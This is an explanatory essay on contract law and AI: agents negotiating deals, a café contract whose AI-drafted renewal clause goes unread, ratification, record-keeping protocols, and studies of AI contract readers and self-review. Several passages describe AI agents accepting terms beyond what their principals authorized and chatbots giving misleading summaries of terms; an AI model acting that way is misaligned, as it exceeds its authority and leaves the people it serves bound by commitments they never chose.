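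Later figures come mainly from Pactum, which supplies the software. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports Pactum's statement that it had helped Walmart negotiate with 2,000 suppliers at once and save 3% on average. Pactum now claims more than 50 large customers with $55 billion of spending, and says one of them, Honeywell, has run over 2,500 autonomous negotiations.

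In these deployments, unlike in variant 3, the companies set limits beforehand on what their software could agree to, and Walmart's chatbot bargained with human suppliers, who could read and consider an offer before accepting. Revilla and Saenz report that Walmart's system settles some restocking terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval, but at the shipping company Maersk a person still approves the final agreement. Advanced Micro Devices, a chipmaker, uses a tool that can mark up routine contracts, such as confidentiality agreements, by itself.

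A company that lets software choose a price between $1.80 and $2.00 has in effect approved every price in that range. The café owner never thought about renewals and so set no range for them.

### Statutes on electronic agents

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute, covered contracts between machines long before language models could negotiate. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14, as it appears in Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, allows the parties' electronic agents to form a contract by interacting, even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the resulting terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form one.

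This answers the objection that a contract needs a human to look at it. The section provides only that a contract "may be formed" in this way, so not every exchange between two programs makes one. Ordinary law still governs the contract's content, so the owner can argue that clause 31 is unconscionable or that the text fails to record the deal.

The missing signature doesn't help the owner much either, although American law requires a signed record for a sale of this size. In an example from the Act's official comments, a company programs its computer to order goods "within particular parameters" when stock runs low, and the computer issues a purchase order containing the company's name. Both the order and the signature count as the company's. The comments don't cover a program that goes outside its parameters, as the owner complains this one did.

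Section 10 lets people undo some errors, but probably not the one in variant 3. It mainly protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as an owner who types 200 bags instead of 20 into the roaster's ordering system. The individual can cancel if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must also tell the other side promptly, follow reasonable instructions about returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. In variant 3, the owner's own agent made the mistake, and the café has been serving the coffee.

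Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) reads the section more generously, as protecting customers from errors made by their AI agents, and notes that providers can't disclaim this protection. It also recommends that providers let customers check and correct transactions, since a customer who had that chance and didn't use it has arguably adopted the result. A review screen would therefore protect customers who use it, but leave those who click past it worse off than if they had never been offered one.

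The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because electronic agents helped to make it, as long as each agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. The Act therefore leaves open whether an owner is responsible for a term that the agent had no instructions to accept.

In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts model trade laws, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* notes that the Model Law carries the same principle across borders. It has no force until a country enacts it. Countries can choose whether to include its provision on unexpected actions, under which a party can't rely on an action by the other side's system if the other side couldn't reasonably have expected it and the party knew or should have known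 that.

That provision would help the café owner more than anything in the American statutes. An owner who asked for one year could say that a 24-month renewal was unexpected. It would be harder to show that the roaster should have realized this, since the roaster hadn't read the renewal either. But a court might reason that anyone who agreed to sell a café one year's worth of coffee should have known that the café didn't expect to buy three years' worth.

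### What the human knew

Courts have had to decide whose knowledge counts when a program makes a bad deal. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. One night in 2017, a fault at Quoine cut off its supply of market prices. When there were almost no other offers, B2C2's trading program used a price that its programmer had set for such an emergency. It sold the currency ether at about ten bitcoins per unit, roughly 250 times the market rate, to customers whose positions Quoine's software was closing automatically. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

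Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 must have known it. Since the programs had no knowledge of their own, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known from when he wrote the program until the trades. He had set the price to protect B2C2 if market prices became unavailable, and had not realized that someone would pay it by mistake, so the majority upheld the contracts. Lord Mance dissented, and would have asked what an honest trader would have thought on learning of trades at such a price.

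The majority's approach works because B2C2's program always gave the same output for the same input, so the programmer's choices determined the price. Hoffman thinks this made the case relatively easy. Nobody at the roaster, or at the company that made its AI, chose a 24-month renewal when setting up the agent. If the court asked only what those people knew, it would always find that they knew nothing about the renewal, and a plea of mistake would nearly always fail.

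Lord Mance's question is more useful for language models because a judge can put it to the roaster without examining any program. But it works best for obvious errors. An honest trader would immediately suspect a price 250 times too high, but an honest roaster might assume the café had agreed to the renewal.

A company can also be responsible for what its software tells people. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a man had asked the airline's chatbot about fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, didn't allow refunds after travel. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded the man C$650.88 in damages, plus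 interest and fees.

The tribunal decided the case as one of negligent misrepresentation, so it isn't authority on whether two agents can make a contract. But it suggests that if the roaster's agent wrote "no commitment after the first year" and the text contained clause 31, the owner could treat the message as a false statement by the roaster. The roaster might reply that it misled no one, because only another program read the message. That reply is weak if the owner's agent accepted the text because of the message, though it is hard to prove why a model accepted anything.

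### Whether two language models can agree

Toomey thinks the law should not enforce deals that exist only between language models. Hoffman's *Agentic...Zombies?* recounts the argument's central example, in which one model offers 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another replies, "You got a deal!" The exchange looks like an agreement to an observer, so a court would have to enforce it under the strictest version of the objective theory, which holds that only outward signs matter in contract law.

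The first step of the argument is about meaning. Some philosophers of language think words mean what a speaker is trying to communicate, and a language model isn't trying to communicate anything. Others think sentences have a literal meaning of their own, but count as a message only if there is some intention behind them. If clouds happened to form the words "I accept", nobody would have accepted anything.

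People usually justify enforcing contracts on the grounds that it respects the parties' choices, protects those who relied on a promise, supports relationships of trust, or makes use of what buyers and sellers know about their own needs. Each justification depends on what goes on in people's minds, so none gives a court a reason to enforce an exchange between two programs that no person has a stake in.

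Toomey concludes that the objective theory is best understood as a rule about evidence. Courts look at outward signs because people can lie about their private thoughts, but they are still trying to find out what the parties agreed. On this view, a court can enforce an agreement between two people to be bound by text a model wrote.

Hoffman largely accepts the theory but doubts that it will settle many disputes. He first replies that legislatures have already dealt with attribution. According to the official comment to section 14, with machines "the requisite intention flows from the programming and use of the machine". The statute treats what the agent did as the act of whoever deployed it, so the agent doesn't need to have a mind. Toomey calls this a fiction that needs its own justification. His objection is fair as philosophy, but a judge in Massachusetts still has to apply the statute.

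In other replies, Hoffman offers a justification. People rely on automated deals, as a supplier does when it ships the widgets. Courts would have a lot of work if they had to look for a "real" human agreement behind every automated purchase. And if businesses could use "my agent did it, not me" as a defence, they would deploy agents more recklessly and deny responsibility whenever a deal turned out badly.

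These replies are convincing about the first year of coffee, because the roaster bought, roasted and delivered the beans and the café sold the drinks. They are less convincing about clause 31, because the roaster could not have relied on it before finding it. The argument about reckless deployment also counts against enforcing windfalls, because enforcement gives businesses a reason to send out agents that push for favourable terms and then not to look at what the agents obtained.

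Others think Toomey's problem doesn't arise. Hoffman reports that Dan Gervais and John Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that contract law never depended on anyone's thoughts, so it doesn't matter that an AI agent has none. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent*, written for practitioners, also argues that courts can leave machine consciousness aside. It focuses instead on which terms the principal (the person the agent acts for) agreed to, when, and by what act.

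In variant 3, the owner did something that counts as assent by telling the agent to get a year's coffee and letting it make the deal. This is unusual because the text did not exist yet. Hoffman points out that the likely disputes are of this kind, in which a person authorized the agent but not the particular transaction. A court then has to decide how far the authorization went.

### Authority and ratification

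With human agents, a principal is bound by a deal that the agent had actual authority to make, which depends on what the principal told the agent. A principal is also bound if the agent had apparent authority, meaning the principal led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent could make the deal. An owner who sends an employee to buy a year's supply of coffee has probably authorized the employee to agree to delivery times and payment dates, but not to commit to two more years of purchases.

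These rules may not apply to software. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006, says that a computer program can't be a legal agent and is only an instrument of the person who uses it. If an AI agent is an instrument, its acts are its owner's acts, and the owner can't argue that it exceeded its authority. This treats the owner more harshly than someone who sent an employee. Applying the agency rules by analogy seems fairer, because people use AI agents to make choices they haven't made themselves.

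If the agent exceeded its authority, the owner can still become bound by ratifying the deal, which means accepting the unauthorized act afterwards. Ratification can be express or by conduct, such as keeping the goods. Under the Restatement, a principal can't ratify only part of a deal, so the owner can't adopt the price of $2,000 a month and reject the renewal. The Restatement also doesn't hold a principal to a ratification made without knowledge of the material facts, unless the principal was aware of not knowing them.

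The second rule resembles the contract rule that people who knowingly act on limited knowledge bear the risk of a mistake. It protects an owner who had good reason to think the agent had followed instructions, but gives much less protection to one who knew there were 6,000 unread words and didn't want to find out what was in them.

| What the owner knows and does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Believes the agent arranged exactly one year, and accepts deliveries during that year | Weak evidence of ratification, because the owner had authorized a year's coffee |
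| Knows the agent accepted a long text that nobody has read, and accepts deliveries during the year | Arguable ratification, because the owner chose to remain ignorant |
| Discovers clause 31 in June, and keeps taking coffee without objecting | Probable ratification |
| Discovers clause 31 in June, and promptly tells the roaster that the agent had no authority to accept it | No ratification, though the parties may dispute on what terms the first year's deliveries took place |

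In one respect, the owner's position is therefore stronger in variant 3 than in variant 1. An owner who only instructed an agent can argue that the instructions limited the agent's authority, much as someone who signs a blank form can sometimes argue that the person who completed it exceeded their authority. An owner who signs a finished text cannot make this argument, because signing adopts the text whatever the earlier instructions said.

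### Twelve thousand purchases in a weekend

A large company faces the same problem many times over. McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association and was chief justice of Michigan, has written a paper on such cases with Hoffman. Hoffman describes one of their hypotheticals, in which a company gives an AI purchasing agent broad authority. Over a weekend, the agent completes 12,000 transactions with hundreds of suppliers. Because of a configuration error, it accepts a clause requiring the company to indemnify the suppliers. On Monday, the staff accept the goods and pay the invoices as usual.

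Hoffman argues that, on an ordinary view of ratification, a company that knowingly takes the benefit of an unauthorized deal has ratified it, including terms that nobody at the company has seen. When the company says it didn't know about an indemnity, its suppliers will answer that it deliberately avoided knowing, which courts call willful blindness.

The company might reply that nobody could have read so much. If each contract is as long as the café's and takes 25 minutes to read, all 12,000 would take 5,000 hours, or about two years and five months for one employee working 40 hours a week.

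The volume of contracts excuses the company from reading all of them, but it is a poor excuse for reading none, because a sample could reveal the error. If the configuration error put the indemnity into every contract, reading any one of them would reveal it. If only 1% contained it, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of those contracts about 95% of the time. Reading that sample would take 125 hours, which a company that makes 12,000 purchases in a weekend can pay for.

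The company has a better defence if it had set the agent to refuse indemnities, had tested that setting, and had no reason to think it had failed, because it then didn't know it was missing something and hadn't simply decided not to look. The defence would last only until someone found the clause. The company would then have to object promptly. Since it can't ratify only part of a deal, it might also have to offer to return goods it has already used or sold.

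Repeating an error across many contracts also increases legal exposure. A wrongly configured agent can sign thousands of identical bad contracts, while a human buyer who misunderstands an indemnity signs only a few. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026), which summarizes a discussion with McCormack and Hoffman, mentions class actions over such errors. Hoffman adds that when agents buy for consumers, penalties for each violation could multiply in the same way.

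The company may then try to pass the loss on. Hoffman lists the businesses that a single failed transaction might involve: the buyer, the supplier, the purchasing platform, the makers of the model, the agent software and its tools, and the payment processor. Unless their contracts allocate losses, each can blame the others. Since AI providers usually disclaim liability, the business that deployed the agent may find that no other business has agreed to cover the loss.

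### Recording what the agents agreed

A court first has to establish what the terms were. The agents may have started from terms on the roaster's website and changed them in a series of messages, so the record may include the published terms, the messages, and each side's logs. In another of McCormack and Hoffman's hypotheticals, the parties dispute which of these is the contract and whether an arbitration clause in the published terms covers the changes.

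In June 2026, the American Arbitration Association and the company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol, an open technical standard meant to prevent that dispute. Fisher and McCormack (2026) argue for it in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* on the grounds that AI agents already negotiate and pay for things through systems designed for people. Payment records show what someone paid, and identity systems show who acted, but neither shows which terms applied.

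Under the Legal Context Protocol, the roaster would publish its terms where an agent can find them. Before committing, the owner's agent would download the terms for that transaction and compute their fingerprint, a string of 64 characters that a standard formula derives from the file. Changing "24 months" to "12 months" in clause 31 would produce a different fingerprint. The system stores the fingerprint with the payment, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If they later disagree, either can recompute the fingerprint from its copy and compare it with the stored one. A sample record from the protocol also names a jurisdiction and a method of resolving disputes.

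How much this proves depends on how much of it a business adopts. Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, a pre-launch draft, requires only a link to the terms. The fingerprint is optional, as are the marker that the other side must accept the terms and the details about disputes. A link alone proves little, since the roaster could replace the file behind it. For private terms, the link may lead only to a statement that the parties will receive them at the time of the transaction.

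The American Arbitration Association acknowledges that the protocol only supplies proof of what the agreement was and doesn't make it enforceable. The association isn't neutral, because it earns its income from resolving disputes and the record can direct parties to a dispute service. Its description of the protocol is still accurate, because a fingerprint can't show that a person read the terms, that the agent had authority to accept them, or what an unclear sentence means.

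In variant 3, a complete record would mostly help the roaster, by proving that clause 31 was in the file the owner's agent downloaded before it paid. The owner would need a log showing that the agent's instructions allowed for one year, but the roaster never saw those instructions. The owner's position would be stronger if the agent had sent the roaster's agent even a short message at the start of the negotiation, such as "authorized for twelve months only".

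## Using AI to read a contract before signing

In variants 1 and 2, the person signing the café agreement could first paste it into a chatbot and ask what it means. Getting an answer takes about a minute, compared with 25 minutes to read the 6,000 words. If the answers are good enough, people could keep signing contracts unread and still know what they are agreeing to.

### What an AI reader does

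An AI reader is a language model that someone uses to summarize, explain or check a contract. Arbel and Becher, in *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers*, call such tools "smart readers" and describe how they can put legal language into plain words, adapt the explanation to the person, interpret terms, and rank contracts by quality. The Regulatory Review's *Contracts and Privacy Policies in the Age of Smart Readers* gives an example from a tablet's licence, in which a dense clause on "controlling law and severability" becomes a short note that California law applies unless the customer lives in the UK, and that if a court refuses to enforce one part of the licence, the rest still applies. An AI reader can also score a contract against the industry average and suggest competitors with better terms. TOSense, described in *Demo* (2025), is a browser extension that answers questions about a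 website's terms.

Suppose clause 31 of the café agreement reads: "This agreement renews automatically for a further 24 months unless either party gives written notice at least 90 days before the end of the initial term." A useful summary would be:

> You commit to 12 months of coffee at $2,000 a month. Unless one of you gives notice by 2 October, you commit to another 24 months, which costs $48,000 more. The deal you described was for one year only.

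A misleading one would be:

> The agreement lasts one year and then renews. Either party can end it with 90 days' notice.

The misleading version is shorter and easier to read. It leaves out the 24 months and presents a deadline as a right to leave at any time, so an owner who relied on it might decide in November to give notice and find that the deadline had passed. The useful version also compares the contract with the deal the parties discussed, which an AI can do only if the owner tells it about that deal.

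### Shorter and simpler text

In *How Smart are Smart Readers?* (2023), Arbel and Becher tested language models on consumer contracts and privacy policies. The models shortened contracts by 66.9% and cut reading time by 14 minutes and 41 seconds, without losing much essential information. Arbel and Becher conclude that AI readers can't replace a lawyer but are already useful for everyday deals where nobody would hire one. The models they tested, including GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, are several generations old, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes.

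Arbel and Becher also report that the models made college-level contracts readable by fifth-grade students, but Arbel's (2024) summary of the study shows that this was the best model's result. On average, the models lowered the reading level by only about one and a half school grades, and some made the text harder. The formulas behind these figures measure features such as sentence length and rare words, not accuracy, so the misleading summary of clause 31 would score very well.

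When the models made mistakes, they often left out a qualification. Netflix's terms made payments non-refundable "to the extent permitted by the applicable law", but the simplified version omitted those words, so customers in places that require refunds might wrongly give up on getting one. A simplified arbitration clause from the *Wall Street Journal* omitted the customer's right to complain to government agencies. When the researchers checked two models' versions of Spotify's terms for 11 traps, both models caught most of them but missed different ones.

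Recent evidence is limited. *APPSI-139* (2026) compares summaries of part of one privacy policy and finds that those by Llama 3 and Kimi were fragmented, while GPT-4o almost copied the original. But the paper presents a competing system, and the models it compares are old. Other evidence is mixed. AI models caught the insurance exclusion that two professors had missed, but the Japanese legal model was poor at spotting problems in existing clauses.

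### What people learn from an AI reader

An accurate summary helps only if its reader ends up knowing more about the contract. Huang, August and Sundaram (2026) tested this with TermSight, a reading tool built on GPT-4o. It shows the original terms beside one-sentence summaries of up to 12 words. Colours show whether a passage favours the company or the user and how relevant it is to that user. Clicking a summary brings up the original passage, and the tool explains difficult phrases with definitions and hypothetical situations.

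Twenty American adults, none of them legal professionals, each read two sets of terms, one with TermSight and one on an ordinary web page with a table of contents. The terms came from Reddit, which had 14 separate policies, and the shopping site Poshmark, which had 15. People had ten minutes for each set and then answered six multiple-choice questions without the tool.

Nineteen of the 20 participants preferred TermSight. They found the terms much easier to read and felt they understood them better, but they answered an average of 2.00 questions correctly with TermSight and 2.15 without it. They recalled slightly more facts with it (1.54 versus 1.30), but that difference could easily be chance.

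Mistakes by the tool probably don't explain this. The researchers checked 116 of its classifications and found five imperfect, and only one of 113 imagined situations was wrong. They suggest that the summaries may have been too short or may have distracted users from the original text. Users also had too much to take in. TermSight marked 172 of the 759 passages in the social media terms as relevant to the user, but only six of these contained answers to the questions.

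The study had 20 participants, so it could have missed a modest benefit. It also quizzed them on a website's many policies, which is different from checking one agreement for one danger. Still, feeling better informed didn't mean that participants knew more. Schwarcz and colleagues found much the same when people read insurance policies for themselves.

A signer can understand a summary perfectly and still be wrong about the contract, because the summary only describes the text that binds them. Even a full and accurate summary takes effort to read. If an AI reader cut the café agreement by 66.9%, about 2,000 words would remain, or eight minutes of reading. Most owners would do better to ask a few specific questions, such as "What is the most I could have to pay?" and "When is the last day I can leave?" These work even for someone who has never heard of automatic renewal. The owner should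 then read the clauses the answers are based on, which takes seconds for clause 31.

### Who pays when the summary is wrong

If the owner's own chatbot wrongly summarizes the contract as letting the café leave in December, the owner normally bears the loss, because the roaster made no false statement.

The result may be different if the roaster supplied the AI reader. Suppose the roaster's signing page has an "Explain this contract" button, and the explanation leads the owner to believe that the commitment ends after a year. Because the roaster provided the explanation to encourage a signature, a court could treat it as the roaster's own misrepresentation, like the shop assistant's description of the cleaning receipt or the answer from Air Canada's chatbot. The roaster would probably point to a notice that only the full text counts. Companies already use similar wording for section headings,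 as Huang and colleagues note of Reddit's terms. But a business that offers an explanation so that customers needn't study the contract has little ground to complain when they rely on it. The case is harder if an independent signing platform wrote the summary, since the roaster may never have seen it.

An owner who used a separate chatbot could try to recover the money from its provider. Arbel (2022) thinks there is limited recourse against the producers and sellers of AI readers. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, point out that AI companies can settle or avoid many legal questions through terms they write themselves. According to *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), under these terms the service may also change without notice, which could include a change of model. An owner therefore can't assume that a reader that worked well last year is still the same.

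Spotify's terms, one of the contracts in Arbel and Becher's tests, limit the company's liability to the greater of $30 or what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Under a similar limit, an owner who paid $20 a month for a chatbot could recover at most $240 of a $48,000 loss.

The saved chat may matter more than a claim against the provider. If the chatbot's summary was wrong, the chat is evidence that the owner was mistaken about the renewal and hadn't simply ignored it, which helps the owner if the roaster knew of the mistake. But if the summary included a clear warning about clause 31 and the owner signed anyway, the roaster could use the chat to show that the owner knew about the renewal.

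### When one model drafts and reviews

In variant 1, the easiest way to check the draft is to type "Are there any problems with this?" into the chat that produced it. But the model may have added the renewal clause because supply agreements usually renew, and for the same reason it may not flag the clause if the owner asks about unusual terms.

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, and measured how often the model still reached the right result. If a model recovers from 80 of 100 errors in the user's message but from only 28 of the same errors in its own answer, its "blind spot" is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that answer without reasoning at length first, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models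 often could correct themselves but didn't start to.

Pasting the draft into a new chat may help the model catch errors, because it won't treat the draft as its own work. But the evidence for this comes from errors that Tsui planted, mostly in mathematical problems. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the mistakes they had actually made when those mistakes were presented as someone else's.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) directly tested reviewing in new chats. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under different conditions.

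| How the model reviewed the work | Planted errors found | Combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Once, in the original chat | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Twice, in the original chat | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| In a new chat with the original request | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| In a new chat with only the finished work | 27.1% | 28.6% |

Asking in a new chat worked better than asking twice in the old one, but the test doesn't show that it works better than asking once. Every method missed more than 70% of the errors. The study was small, included no contracts, and used an automatic rule to decide whether a comment matched a planted error, so the exact rates may not apply to the café.

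For clause 31, the owner also needs to tell the new chat what was agreed. The clause is lawful and clear, so a model given only the contract has little reason to flag it. The owner could paste in the draft with a message such as "We agreed on one year and nothing after that. Which clauses could keep me paying for longer?" Looking for a specific conflict is much easier than looking for anything that might be wrong.

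### Whether a different model helps

Another model may notice what the drafting model missed. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models that answered questions and checked answers. They measured the gain from checking as the percentage of approved answers that were right minus the percentage of all answers that were right. Models gained little from checking their own answers and more when a model from a different family checked them. The largest gains were in mathematics and logic, where a wrong step is easier to identify than an unwelcome contract term.

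Models from different companies share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

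Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same problem in newer models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If two models each err on 8% of questions, both will be wrong on 0.6% of questions if their errors are unrelated, but on almost 5% if the correlation is 0.56 (0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92). The second model would then be right on only about four in ten of the questions the first got wrong.

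A check that catches four mistakes in ten is worth a minute of the owner's time, but the models that achieved this rate were not reading contracts. The closest evidence on contracts is less encouraging, because all six models in Arbel and Hoffman's experiment missed the same five unusual agreements. Approval from two AI models is therefore much less reassuring than approval from two independent lawyers.

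### Should courts expect people to use AI readers?

If reading a contract takes almost no time, people have less excuse for not doing it. In the earlier software example, a buyer would have spent $9.50 of time to avoid a risk worth $2. With an AI reader, the check might take one minute, or $1 of time, and would be worthwhile if the AI is accurate and the buyer can find a better seller just as quickly. Stricter enforcement would give people a reason to check. If browsers checked contracts automatically, there might be enough informed customers to put pressure on sellers.

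The duty to read is already strict for signed contracts, so a stricter approach would mostly narrow the exceptions. Clendenning escaped the clause in his car rental contract partly because the company knew he hadn't read the form at the airport counter. A rental company could now argue that a customer in his position could have used AI on his phone to get an explanation of the form in seconds.

Arbel and Becher warn that AI readers might lead judges and policymakers to become less vigilant too early. Companies could word terms so that a model misreads them, and the legal system is badly equipped to detect this, according to The Regulatory Review article. Companies might also offer worse terms to customers who don't use an AI reader. Arbel adds that an AI reader may present unenforceable terms as binding, so customers give up rights they still have.

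The warning is persuasive for standard-form contracts. The TermSight results suggest that people may not learn what a contract says even from a mostly accurate tool, so courts would be holding them to knowledge they may not have. And a customer who learns of a harsh term in a phone contract still can't change it. Evidence that ordinary people using current models reliably answer questions about their own contracts could weaken the warning. But even perfect reading wouldn't justify dropping the rules against grossly unfair terms, because those rules also apply to people who read their contracts.

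Uri Benoliel and Shmuel Becher, in a proposal reviewed on Jotwell, would relax the duty to read when a consumer contract is unreadable and require companies to draft readable ones. Companies could reply that any text is readable if a chatbot can explain it. Courts should be slow to accept that argument, because it would leave customers to decipher the company's drafting with a chatbot and bear the loss if the explanation is wrong.

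Because AI makes contracts quick to read, courts can also expect more of suppliers. In variant 2, the roaster could have checked its own form in a minute, so it has even less excuse for not knowing about clause 31. It also chose to send the form and, unlike a phone customer, could have changed the wording.

### Confirming the few terms that matter most

The café agreement could cost the owner $72,000, and clause 31 accounts for two-thirds of that. Confirming a handful of terms separately would therefore deal with most of the risk without anyone studying 6,000 words. The owner and the roaster could each complete a short sheet before looking at the draft:

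- What is the café buying, and at what price?
- On what date does the commitment end?
- What happens after that date?
- What is the most the café can have to pay if nothing goes wrong?

The owner would write "31 December" and "$24,000". A person or an AI comparing those answers with the draft would find a conflict with clause 31. Answering from memory matters because if the chatbot fills in the sheet from its own draft and asks the owner to tick a box, the owner may approve the 24 months as readily as the rest.

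The parties can also sign the sheet and state that it prevails over the longer document. If nobody compares the two and clause 31 stays in, the owner still has a signed term ending the commitment in December and can rely on it without asking a court to correct the longer document. Online shops similarly protect themselves by checking an order before accepting it, which lets them cancel a sale at a mistaken price.

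Hoffman (2023) goes further and proposes a state law to reduce the number of written contracts. It would reverse the usual writing requirement and cut off the supply of cheap forms. The idea is attractive in the café example, where a handshake would have given the parties a year of coffee with no renewal. But the owner and the roaster would still benefit from a one-page record of the price and dates.

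A short sheet can't cover dangers that nobody thought to list, such as a clause that makes the owner personally liable for the café's debts or requires the café to buy all its coffee from this roaster. An AI can help find these if the owner gives it the draft and the completed sheet and asks for every obligation in the draft that isn't on the sheet.

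## Whether the signature is a decision or a formality

In variant 1, the café owner typed 20 words, an AI returned 6,000, and the owner signed them unread. The duty to read makes the owner answerable for the result, but it doesn't settle whether the owner decided anything by signing. Someone who thinks the owner didn't could argue as follows:

1. Signing a document makes its terms binding.
2. A person who signs a document unread has not chosen its clauses.
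3. Whoever selects the clauses settles what the commitment is.
4. The AI selected the clauses.
5. The AI is therefore the effective author of the commitment, and the signature is a formality.

### A formality that the law requires

The first premise is sound, apart from exceptions such as fraud and mistake, but it makes the word "formality" ambiguous. In Britain, people call royal assent a formality because no monarch has refused it since Queen Anne in 1708, but a bill cannot become law without it.

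The owner's signature is similar. The 6,000-word contract bound nobody until the parties signed it, and afterwards it could cost the café $72,000. The signature could be called a formality only in the sense that it didn't affect the wording.

### What the owner chose without reading

The second premise, that people haven't chosen the clauses of an unread document, is too broad. The owner chose coffee, $2,000 a month and one year, and those terms are in the draft because the owner typed them. In *Re-Engineering Humanity*, a book about how technology shapes behaviour, Frischmann and Selinger (2018) make the same point about mortgages and insurance, where people skip the fine print but still think about the price.

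If blanket assent is real, the owner also accepted the ordinary clauses, such as those on spoiled deliveries. But the premise is true of clause 31, because the owner had never thought about a renewal. At most, then, the AI is the author of part of the commitment. It wrote nearly all of the words, but the owner chose $24,000 of the $72,000.

### Lawyers, form books and the power to refuse

Clients have long signed their lawyers' drafts unread, and landlords have copied leases out of form books. Few people would call those signatures mere formalities. But if whoever selects the clauses settles the commitment, as the third premise holds, then the lawyers and form-book writers were the effective authors of those contracts, just as AI is of the contracts it drafts.

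One could accept that the lawyer was effectively the author all along and that this rarely mattered. A lawyer owes the client competence and loyalty, can explain why a clause is there, and may have to pay for a careless draft. A form book carries no such duties, but earlier users have found some of its faults. Letting someone else choose the words is an old practice, but AI drafting removes much of what made it reasonable. The café's text was new, and the company behind the chatbot had probably disclaimed liability for it.

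The owner also kept a veto, since they could have struck out clause 31 or refused to sign. A veto can affect a text even if nobody uses it, because a lawyer who expects the client to read a draft will leave out what the client would reject. But the chatbot had no information about what this owner would reject beyond those 20 words, and the owner couldn't veto a clause they didn't know about. The veto is therefore weak evidence that the owner chose the renewal. It is a better reason to hold the owner responsible, because using it would have taken little effort.

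### Where the clauses came from

The fourth premise, that the AI selected the clauses, leaves out the people who wrote its training material. Lawyers drafted 24-month renewals for real deals, and the model was trained on their work. Those lawyers may not have chosen much either. Arbel and Hoffman observe that people draft from old templates, so obscure boilerplate ends up in deals its writers never had in mind. They also cite research that traces merger agreements back through generations of earlier ones. The AI company also influenced the selection, because its training and standing instructions shape what the model does when a user leaves a point open.

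But none of these people put a 24-month renewal into a one-year coffee deal. That combination first appeared in the owner's chat.

It is debatable whether the model "selected" the 24-month term. If 24 months was an unlikely length that the software happened to pick, the process resembles a random draw more than an author's choice. However, the model set the odds and fitted the number into a coherent clause with a notice period. The premise that the model selected the term is true if "selected" means only that the model's output fixed the wording.

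### Cause, meaning and responsibility

The word "author" can mean whoever or whatever produced a text, whoever's intention gives it meaning, or whoever must answer for it. Who or what counts as the author in each sense differs from clause to clause.

| Question about authorship | The price | Clause 31 |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the words to be there? | The owner's request | The model, working from its training and a request that left the point open |
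| Whose intention gives them meaning? | The owner's and the roaster's | Nobody's, so a court relies on ordinary meaning |
| Who answers for them? | The owner and the roaster | The owner, who might then have a claim against the AI company |

The argument shows that the AI produced clause 31, but not that the clause means what the AI intended. Nor can the AI be the responsible party, because it can't pay for coffee or defend a lawsuit. An owner who tells the roaster "the AI wrote that" is right about where the clause came from, but the roaster can reply that the owner signed it. That signature had a large effect on who has to pay, even though it didn't change the clause's content.

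### A test for each clause

Classifying the signature on a 6,000-word contract as either a decision or a formality is bound to be wrong for some clauses. It is better to ask, for each clause, whether the signer would have refused to sign if that clause had been different.

The test is about what this owner, who read nothing, would have done if a clause had been different. The owner would probably have rejected clause 31 if someone had pointed it out. That matters under section 211(3) of the Restatement, which protects signers from terms they would have refused, but it doesn't count here because the test holds the signer's actual behaviour fixed and nobody pointed the clause out.

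If the roaster had wanted $3,000 a month, the owner might well have walked away, so the price was the owner's decision. The owner made that decision at the handshake, before signing. An owner who reads nothing would have signed even a draft that misprinted the price as $3,000. The first invoice would have revealed the mistake, and a court could have corrected the document because the two sides had agreed on $2,000.

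The owner would have signed just the same if clause 31 had set the renewal at 12 or 60 months instead of 24, or if the clause had been deleted, so the signature was a formality as far as that clause was concerned.

A careful reader would object to a 60-month renewal, so that person's signature is also a decision about clause 31, provided they understand the clause. Many people in the home insurance experiment misread the policy in front of them, and a reader who mistakes clause 31 for a right to leave at any time has not decided to accept a long renewal.

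A skimmer who looks at the first page and anything with a dollar sign would catch a wrong price but miss clause 31, which mentions only months and days. Layout matters because the same skimmer would probably have stopped if the first page had included the line "Maximum commitment: $72,000".

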